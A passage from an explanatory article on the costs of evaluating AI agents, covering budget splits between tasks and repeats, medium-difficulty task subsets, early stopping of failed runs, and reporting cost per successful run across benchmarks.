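| Environment | 500 runs × $0.10 | $50 |
| Grading by a language model | 500 runs × $0.40 | $200 |
| Log reading by a person | 50 trajectories × $12 | $600 |
| Task writing | 100 tasks × $50 | $5,000 |
| Total | | $6,600 |

Writing the tasks accounts for three quarters of the total, but the shop pays for that only once. Testing a second agent on the same tasks would cost $1,600.

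The proportions can be very different for other benchmarks. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects the costs of several research benchmarks. In PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. When the agent used OpenAI's o1, the model calls cost about $8,000. Grading cost $1,320 with the small model o3-mini, but would have cost about $16,600 with o1. In MLE-Bench, agents have 24 hours to train models for each of 75 data-science competitions. Renting the graphics processors costs about $2,700 per pass, which is roughly half of the total when the agent uses o1-preview.

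Environments can cost money even while the agent is idle. According to *Pricing and Billing*, Hugging Face charges for every minute a job is starting or running, which includes time the agent spends waiting for a slow model.

### What evaluators have paid

As of 2025, Kapoor and colleagues had spent about $40,000 on the 21,730 runs of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), or $1.84 per run. The average cost of testing one agent ranged from $13 on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, to over $450 on Online Mind2Web, a set of website tasks. The team did not run Claude Opus 4.1 there because they estimated that it would cost about $20,000. These figures are mostly for one run per task, and Hugging Face calculates that eight runs per task would have raised the total to about $320,000.

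Costs in 2026 vary even more. In *TheoPhysEval* (Raju, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of 50 research problems in theoretical physics for less than $3 each, so a full pass cost under $150. The preview of the OpenRSI Index, a benchmark in which agents improve the training of AI models, lists sample tasks that take 5,815 to 20,864 hours on an H100 graphics processor per run. At the $2.50 per hour that Hugging Face assumes, one run would cost about $15,000 to $52,000, and five runs of the largest task would cost about $260,000.

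In some benchmarks between these extremes, each task is a whole software project and a run can involve hundreds of tool calls. In November 2026, Rogge ran six open models on one such benchmark, Google's Physical-Engineering's Last Exam, entirely on Hugging Face's infrastructure. He notes that such a test usually needs a workstation and a laptop that stays awake for a day.

Cost and speed also affect which models get tested and how thoroughly. Roig left out the largest Llama model and the DeepSeek models partly because they were slow, and eight passes through his 570 items would have taken almost 30,000 calls per model. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) compares the company's own system with commercial models. On a legal benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 had three runs per task at low and medium effort but only one at high effort, the most expensive setting. The most capable and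 expensive agents may therefore have the least certain scores.

### More tasks or more repeats?

An evaluator who can still add tasks has to divide the budget between tasks and repeats. Let *a* be the cost of preparing one task and *c* the full cost of one run, including the environment and grading. The best split follows from the variance formula for a claim about similar tasks:

1. A task with *n* runs costs *a* + *nc*, so a budget *B* pays for *M* = *B* / (*a* + *nc*) tasks.
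2. The variance of the score is (between-task variance + within-task variance / *n*) / *M*.
3. Substituting *M* gives a variance of (between-task variance + within-task variance / *n*) × (*a* + *nc*) / *B*.
4. Multiplying this out leaves two terms that depend on *n*. One is *nc* × between-task variance, which grows with *n*, and the other is *a* × within-task variance / *n*, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

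*n* = √((*a*/*c*) × within-task variance / between-task variance),

with at least one run per task. The budget doesn't appear in the result, so a larger budget should pay for more tasks and not for more runs of each.

In the shop's bill, *a* is $50 and *c* is $2. If the within-task variance is 0.1125 and the between-task variance 0.115, as in the earlier example with 500 tasks, the best number of runs is √(25 × 0.98), or about 5. Apart from log reading, the shop has $6,000 to spend:

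| Runs per task | Tasks the budget pays for | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 4.4 points |
| 2 | 111 | 3.9 points |
| 5 | 100 | 3.7 points |
| 10 | 85 | 3.9 points |
| 20 | 66 | 4.3 points |

Anything from two to ten runs gives nearly the same precision, so rough estimates of the costs and variances are good enough.

If tasks were free, the formula would give zero, so the evaluator should run each task once and use as many tasks as possible. A run on a new task averages out luck in both the run and the choice of tasks, while a repeat averages out only luck in the run. The shop's $6,000 would then pay for 3,000 runs. Running 3,000 tasks once each would give a standard error of 0.9 points, compared with 1.5 points for running 600 tasks five times each.

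Repeats are a better use of the budget when experts have to write the tasks, because each new task costs more. For *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) worked with 14 specialised data companies to produce 206 tasks in fields such as chip design and law. If a task cost $500 to prepare and a run still cost $2, the best number of runs per task would be about 16. But if each run cost $400, as in PaperBench, it would be one.

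The best split also depends on how the evaluator will use the tasks. If ten agents share the cost of the shop's tasks, preparation costs $5 per agent and task, and the best number of runs falls from five to two. A comparison of two agents needs more repeats, because the difference between them usually varies less from task to task than their scores do, and the run noise of both agents adds up. If the standard deviation between tasks is 27 points, as in the earlier comparison, the best number is about six runs per task for each agent. These numbers minimise the error of an average score, but an evaluator who wants to report pass^k needs at least *k* runs per task, even if the formula gives fewer.

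### When the test set is fixed

Most evaluators use an existing benchmark with a fixed set of tasks. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500, and adding another would make an evaluator's score incomparable with published ones. Once evaluators have run every task, repeating them is often the only way left to spend the budget, even though repeats improve only the estimate of performance on those tasks.

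Cheap variations of existing tasks are only a partial solution. Roig's 570 items come from 19 question templates, each with 30 random sets of values and data. The variation makes it harder for a model to memorise answers, but closely related versions add less information than the same number of new tasks would.

The evaluator can also run a second benchmark that tests the same kind of work, or pay someone to read the logs. If half the tasks are faulty, as in τ-bench's airline set, finding the faults will improve the result more than running the tasks again.

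### Running only the medium-difficulty tasks

Evaluators who can't afford to run every task may run only a subset. This works very well for question-answering tests. Hugging Face cites studies where 100 questions replaced 14,000 with an error of about 2%, and where models kept nearly the same ranking with less than a hundredth of the computation. For agents, it estimates that the possible reduction is only two to three and a half times.

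That estimate comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, March 2026), which used published results from eight benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had 101 agents in 23 scaffolds, and seven HAL benchmarks had 13 to 38 agents each in two scaffolds. The method keeps only tasks solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. A task that every agent solves, or that none does, can't help rank them. Under a standard model of test questions, a task's information about ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of solving it, so a task is most informative when *p* is 50%.

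Ndzomga compared this filter with five other ways of choosing the same number of tasks: at random, evenly across difficulty levels, the easiest, the hardest, and a greedy method that keeps adding whichever task best improves the prediction of past scores. Every test excluded the results of the agents to be ranked when choosing tasks. Some tests excluded single agents or a random fifth of all agents. The harder tests excluded all the agents in one scaffold, or agents that appeared later than the rest.

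The rank correlation between the subset scores and the full scores is 1 if both put the agents in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. *R*² measures how well the subset predicts the full scores. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 if they are no better than guessing the average for every agent, and negative if they are worse.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Tasks kept | Rank correlation, new scaffold | Rank correlation, later agents | Median saving per agent |
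|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 39 | 0.98 | 0.98 | |
| GAIA | 165 | 82 | 0.93 | 0.97 | $70 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 21 | 0.90 | 0.97 | $95 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 93 | | 0.95 | $39 |
| τ-bench airline | 50 | 28 | 0.96 | 0.95 | $10 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 15 | 0.91 | 0.90 | $44 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 95 | 0.91 | 0.93 | $189 |

The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on these seven benchmarks. It failed on the eighth, SciCode, where only 4 of 65 tasks were of medium difficulty. Averaged over all tests, the filter's rank correlation was 0.91, compared with 0.89 for the easiest tasks, 0.82 for random ones and 0.64 for the hardest. The easiest tasks did well mainly because, on hard benchmarks, they are largely the same tasks as the medium-difficulty ones.

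Predictions of the actual scores were much worse. With the best selection method for each benchmark, *R*² averaged 0.90 when a single agent was left out but 0.65 for agents in a new scaffold, while the corresponding rank correlations were 0.95 and 0.92. On Online Mind2Web, *R*² was negative for a new scaffold even though the order stayed largely correct. A new scaffold can change how scores on the medium tasks relate to scores on the full set. If the change is similar for all agents, the predicted scores will be wrong but the order will stay the same.

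The two customer-service agents compared earlier scored 55% and 85% on all four tasks. Without task A, which both always solved, and task D, which both mostly failed, they would have scored 60% and 100%. The order is the same, but the gap grows from 30 to 40 points. The subset also leaves out the second agent's 40% success rate on D, which the first agent never solved. A subset of medium-difficulty tasks is therefore a poor choice for a safety team looking for the first signs of a new ability.

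Although the tests cover eight benchmarks, they provide limited evidence about new scaffolds. Each HAL benchmark has only two scaffolds, so the test there consists of choosing tasks with one and ranking agents in the other. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has a far wider variety of scaffolds, but random subsets did just as well as the filter there on average. The filter's main advantage is that it avoids an unlucky random subset, such as the worst one on Online Mind2Web, which had a rank correlation of 0.54.

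The correlations probably also overstate how well a cheap test would work in practice. The runs in the subset are part of the full benchmark score, so an agent that was lucky in those runs moves up in both rankings. New runs on the subset would agree less closely with the full ranking, especially on the HAL benchmarks, where most agents had one run per task. Even the best method for each benchmark put about one pair of agents in ten in the wrong order in the new-scaffold test. Most of these pairs probably had similar scores, and those are the agents a buyer is most likely to be choosing between.

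Ndzomga recommends the following procedure:

1. Run at least five to ten agents on the full benchmark to estimate how hard each task is. Stable results take closer to fifteen.
2. Keep the tasks with pass rates from 30% to 70%. If these are fewer than a tenth of all tasks, widen the range to 25–75% and then to 15–85%.
3. Run new agents on these tasks only, and publish their ranks instead of their scores.
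4. Occasionally run the full benchmark, and choose new tasks if the rank correlation falls below 0.75.

The last step becomes urgent after a sudden jump in ability, because medium tasks become easy and stop separating the best agents. The Terminal-Bench data cover only three and a half months, which is too short to show how long a selection lasts. The procedure is also of little use to a company that will test only three agents, since the first step would need all three.

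Ndzomga could do this study only because HAL and Terminal-Bench publish each agent's result on every task. Hugging Face estimates that using each expensive run twice would save more money than all methods of shrinking benchmarks combined. It recommends a shared log format, Every Eval Ever, so that evaluators can reuse each other's runs.

### Stopping hopeless runs

Failed runs often cost more than successful ones. In a comparison of general-purpose and specialised agents, Hugging Face found that they cost 20% to 54% more. If the shop's agent succeeds 55% of the time and its failures cost 40% more, failed runs account for 53% of the spending on runs. Stopping each failed run halfway would reduce that total spending by about 27%.

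Hopeless runs are hard to recognise. A rule might stop an agent that has made the same failed tool call ten times, or one that has spent a certain amount. According to *AI Agents That Matter* (2025), the developers of the coding scaffold SWE-Agent capped each run at $4. Such rules also stop some runs that would have succeeded. If the shop's rule stopped 1 in 20 would-be successes, the score would fall from 55% to about 52%, and a slow but steady agent would lose more than a fast one.

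Evaluators can use saved logs to test a rule for stopping runs early, by counting how many successful runs it would have cut short. If it would have stopped none of 200 independent successes, it probably stops fewer than 1.5% of successful runs in general. Evaluators need to repeat this check for agents that work differently. A safer rule stops a run only once its score can no longer change, for example after the agent has sent an irreversible refund to the wrong customer. Even then, the evaluator has no record of what the agent would have done next, including any later policy violations.

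### More repeats for unstable tasks

Repeating a task that always ends the same way adds nothing to the precision of the score. For a fixed set of tasks, the error is smallest when the number of runs of each task is proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the agent's success rate on it. In the four-task example, tasks A and D ended the same way every time. Running A and D once each, B eight times and C ten times would reduce the standard error from about 8 points to about 6 with the same 20 runs. This assumes that A and D are stable, and five runs of each are too few to establish that.

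Evaluators can easily bias a score by repeating only some tasks based on their early results. Suppose they run every task twice, run those with mixed results eight more times, and score all the runs. A task with a true success rate of 80% has a 64% chance of succeeding twice and scoring 100%. It has a 32% chance of mixed results, in which case its ten runs will average 74%. Its expected score is 0.64 × 100% + 0.32 × 74%, or 88%. A task with a true rate of 20% would get 12%. The errors cancel only if the test set has as many hard tasks as easy ones, so a good agent will usually look better than it is.

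To avoid the bias, evaluators can use the first two runs only to decide how many more runs each task gets, and calculate the score from new runs. Every task then needs at least one new run, including those that looked stable. They also have to average the task scores rather than the individual runs.

### Reporting cost with the score

An agent's costs should be reported with its score, because the score depends partly on how much the agent may spend. But spending more doesn't always help. Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. On Online Mind2Web, the scaffold SeeAct with GPT-5 solved 42% of the tasks for $171, while BrowserUse with Claude Sonnet 4 solved 40% for $1,577.

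Measuring cost in dollars shows what a buyer pays, but prices change. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, so the same dollar cap would then have bought five times as many tokens. Token counts stay valid when prices change, but they don't reflect price differences between models, and a token from one model can cost over a hundred times as much as a token from another. The choice of unit also affects which agents look efficient. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the accuracy-cost frontier for one of eight HAL benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues measured cost in dollars, and for three when they measured it in tokens.

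Token use also varies widely between current models. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports an average of about 150,000 output tokens per task for Inkling 2 Small and 31,000 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort. If a report gives the input, output and cached token counts, along with the prices and their date, readers can recalculate the cost when prices change.

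The *cost per successful run* is the average cost of a run divided by the success rate, so it includes the money spent on failures. On Online Mind2Web it was $1.36 for SeeAct with GPT-5 and $13.14 for BrowserUse with Claude Sonnet 4. Noeri's figures for the legal benchmark, Harvey LAB, allow the same calculation for newer models. The last column adds $5 per run for a person to check the result:

| Model and effort | Success rate | Cost per run | Cost per success | Cost per success with checking |
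|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 18.5% | $6.40 | $35 | $62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 18.0% | $5.34 | $30 | $57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 16.3% | $2.35 | $14 | $45 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, extra high | 7.7% | $1.29 | $17 | $82 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, medium | 6.2% | $0.63 | $10 | $91 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, low | 3.0% | $0.33 | $11 | $178 |

Leaving out the cost of checking results, GPT-6.2 Sol at medium effort is the cheapest way to get a success. With checking included, it costs twice as much as Claude Opus 5.5 at low effort, because a lawyer would have to read about 16 of its results to find a good one, compared with about six for Opus. The cost per success is therefore most useful where software can recognise failures cheaply, as good tests can for code. The figure is also uncertain when successes are rare. GPT-6.2 Sol's success rate at low effort has a standard error of 0.8 points, and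 raising or lowering the rate by that much would change its cost per success from $11 to about $9 or $15.
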